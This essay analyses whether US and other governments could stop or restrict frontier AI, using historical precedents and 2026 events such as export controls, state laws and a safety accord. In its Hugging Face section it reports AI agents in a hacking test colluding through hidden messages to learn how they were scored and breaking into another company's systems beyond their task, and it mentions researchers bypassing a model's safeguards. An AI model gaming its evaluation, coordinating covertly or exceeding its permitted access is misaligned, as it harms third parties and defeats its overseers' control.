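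Such a review would start from a very different position, because many of the people judging frontier AI already depend on it. It might show that the models are worth even more than officials thought. If it revealed problems, officials would more likely restrict some uses than end them all. After the Challenger disaster, the American government stopped launching commercial satellites on the Shuttle but kept sending crews. The Pentagon could similarly keep using AI for logistics but stop agents from proposing targets. That would reduce one danger, but developers would still have a large market for more capable models.

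## Who could end state support for frontier AI, and what that would stop

If the Pentagon stopped buying frontier AI, the leading developers would lose a customer but keep most of their income. The American supersonic airliner, the Clinch River breeder reactor and the nuclear-powered aircraft all ended when public money ended, because no company would fund them on its own. Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI development, so it would continue if a government withdrew its support.

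### Public money and private money

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on the company's November 2026 securities filing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

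Direct public funding is tiny by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these come to less than a thousandth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's commitments run over several years and agencies have bought other AI services since, but public payments a hundred times larger would still be less than a tenth of those commitments.

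Anthropic's revenue kept growing in 2026 even after the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other companies' models. A $200 million contract is about 1% of the company's third-quarter revenue.

Governments also support AI in ways that require little public spending. The Trump administration has sped up permits for data centres, and in December 2025 it ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Ending this kind of help would probably slow developers more than cancelling their government contracts.

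Germany's reactors are a closer precedent than the airliner. Their owners were making money, so the state had to forbid them to continue. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2016 that parts of the 2011 exit law violated the companies' property rights, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. American AI companies would probably make similar claims, although American courts often uphold safety rules without requiring compensation.

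A government can therefore retire frontier AI from its own offices and armed forces just by withdrawing support. But it would need a prohibition to cancel a company's next model, phase out existing models, or renounce the technology for the whole country.

A ban is harder to pass than a budget cut. The airliner's opponents had to win in only one house of Congress to block its funding. To ban frontier AI, opponents would need both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If Congress does nothing, development continues. A ban also wouldn't save the government much money, so opponents would lack the argument that won over many of the airliner's former supporters.

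### Orders, budgets, courts and state laws

By early December 2026 the US executive branch had restricted frontier models only briefly. President Trump had at first opposed restrictions. In May he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI because, as Fortune (2026) reported, he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June invited companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

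Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

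The government imposed the controls after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed no unusual ability, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

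The episode shows that the executive already has a powerful tool. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying the same standard industry-wide would essentially halt new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because it also said that every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a longer one might have disrupted development as well as sales.

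At the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group on 26 June. It got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need federal approval in practice, whatever the order says. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its argument is plausible because a request is hard to refuse two weeks after a competitor has had to switch off its best models. Outsiders cannot check how the system works, because the administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

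Congress could refuse agencies the money to buy frontier models, but that would leave private development untouched. Its members have mostly proposed regulation instead. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) describes an outline for one bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to do AI research, and pay penalties for violations.

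The frontier AI laws that US states have passed mainly require disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the one in Illinois. New York's legislature first voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left out this ban.

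| Decision point | Action by early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Invites companies to share models before release | Voluntary disclosure to the government |
| Export controls, 12 June | Took two models offline | Restriction for 18 days |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Limited the release of GPT-5.6 | Delay of about two weeks |
| Congress | Hearings and bills | No restriction yet |
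| Courts | Lawsuits against OpenAI | No restriction yet |
| California, since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Similar rules, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and auditing |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

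In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so the attack is a useful test of how governments respond to an AI accident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Some joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that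 the attack was outside their task.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so it was at most a temporary loss of control. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential information from their report.

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, members of the House proposed a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, a Democratic lawmaker tried to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Neither proposal had become law by early December.

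The White House chose self-regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September. It calls for companies to set up internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. In June the administration had taken two models offline because somebody might misuse them, but it responded to an actual break-in with this voluntary accord.

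California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. He called this a public nuisance and asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

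How much the California lawsuit could stop depends on which changes a judge orders. A private group's narrower lawsuit asks a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI could obey that order and keep building the same models.

So far the response has followed the familiar pattern of fixing the problem and continuing, with a shorter pause than usual. NASA stopped flying the Shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger disaster. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, it announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. NASA had more reason to pause, because Challenger killed seven people and nobody is known to have died in the break-in.

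A more important difference is that the government had to approve new spending before an airship or Shuttle programme could continue after a crash, while OpenAI needed no such approval. Private funding therefore removes the main way accidents helped to end earlier programmes.

Legal liability could restore some of that pressure. Senator Josh Hawley argued at a hearing in September that AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. If the payments were large enough, some tests and products might no longer be worthwhile, much as Swedish companies closed old reactors because of new cooling requirements. Existing criminal law is poorly suited to this. CyberScoop notes that the federal law on computer break-ins requires specific intent, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked for a break-in.

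### What voters want

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

These answers show that people support restraint, but not that they would change their vote to get it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any named AI. The issue has since become more prominent. CyberScoop reports that a backlash against AI featured in the 2026 midterm elections across the political spectrum, and House Democrats have promised investigations and new rules from January.

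Much of the backlash is about data centres, which people can see from their homes. The early German protests similarly began with people who lived near a planned reactor. Local opposition could lead states or towns to refuse permission for data centres, slowing AI development without any decision about AI itself. But a company refused in one state can build in another, unless opponents win a national law, as the German movement eventually did.

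The German movement could also work through a small party, the Greens. Small parties have almost no chance of winning seats in American elections, so opponents of AI have to win over one of the two large ones. They must also persuade people who use the technology. Few voters had anything to lose when Congress cancelled the supersonic airliner, but a ban on frontier models would take away a tool that many voters now use every week.

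### Whether a state could stop alone

Nixon could give up germ weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. If the United States gave up frontier AI, nuclear weapons would still deter a nuclear or conventional attack. But they would be much less useful against spying, cyberattacks or a rival's faster economic growth, because no president could credibly threaten nuclear war over those.

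A state that stops alone also prevents less harm than it would if everyone stopped. Suppose keeping frontier AI is worth 7 to a state, after allowing for substitutes and costs, and the state counts the expected harm as 10. If everyone stops, the state gives up 7 to avoid 10 and is better off. If a rival carries on and causes 80% of the harm anyway, the state gives up 7 to avoid only 2, so it has reason to continue.

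The exact reach of American restrictions is a matter of guesswork, but it is clearly limited. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the federal testing framework does not restrict open models after their release, and quotes a source who said China did not care about the American government's approval. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the June controls were hard to sustain because similar abilities were available elsewhere. That probably helps explain why they did not last, although Anthropic had also fixed the fault that prompted them.

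Smaller states can act alone to stop the use of a model within their borders. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country in 2023, and allowed it back about a month later, after OpenAI made changes. But OpenAI continued its research in the United States. The United States could have more effect, because it hosts the leading developers and can restrict sales of advanced chips. It could probably slow down alone by giving up some of its lead, but it could not indefinitely keep the rest of the world from catching up.

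A joint halt would need better verification than the ban on biological weapons had. Inspectors would have to show that no state was secretly training a frontier model, which takes a lot of hardware:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A leading AI chip from 2023 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a training run of that size lasting 100 days needs about 29,000 chips. These would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A secret site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years for the same run. But if better algorithms cut the number of operations needed tenfold, it would take less than ten months, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites as research advanced.

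They would also have to check what the known data centres were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. METR's work at OpenAI gives an idea of the difficulty. Its investigators were there by invitation and had about 1,300 transcripts from a single incident, but they still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Inspectors from a rival state would presumably get less help than METR did.

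### Giving up one kind of AI

Nixon renounced biological weapons, a single category of unconventional weapons that the armed forces hardly needed and that had its own factory, laboratories and stocks. Governments could look for a similar category within AI.

In the clearest existing commitment, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even when it is clear who gives the final order, it is hard to say whether a human is really in control if AI has filtered the warnings and drafted the options. Neither state gave up much by agreeing, because neither had an obvious reason to let a machine make that decision.

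Renouncing superintelligence would give up far more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that this would be safe and the public strongly supported it. But developers improve their models step by step, and nobody knows which step would produce superintelligence. A government could instead ban training runs above a fixed number of operations. That limit would be clear, but an equally dangerous model that took fewer operations to train would be legal. The 1970 proposal to ban only toxins that came from living organisms had the same fault.

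Hacking looks like a more practical category, and the September accord already requires companies to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. That requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI plainly did not intend. But it does not cover intended attacks, and even a broader promise would be complicated by defenders' need to find vulnerabilities too. In June the American government treated Fable 5's ability to find them as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called the same behaviour routine defensive work.

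The commitments with the clearest boundaries therefore tend to require giving up the least. A general-purpose model also has no separate part that can be given up, as the United States handed the Pine Bluff plant to civilian researchers while keeping its nerve gas. The same model can plan deliveries, write software and search for ways into a network, so its developer can only try to block the uses it has promised to prevent.

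A narrow promise might still be extended. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons made it embarrassing to keep toxins, and he gave those up within three months. The accord allows for something similar by stating that its measures might eventually belong in law. But Nixon extended his promise to weapons with little military value, whereas AI companies would be extending theirs to products that earn them money.
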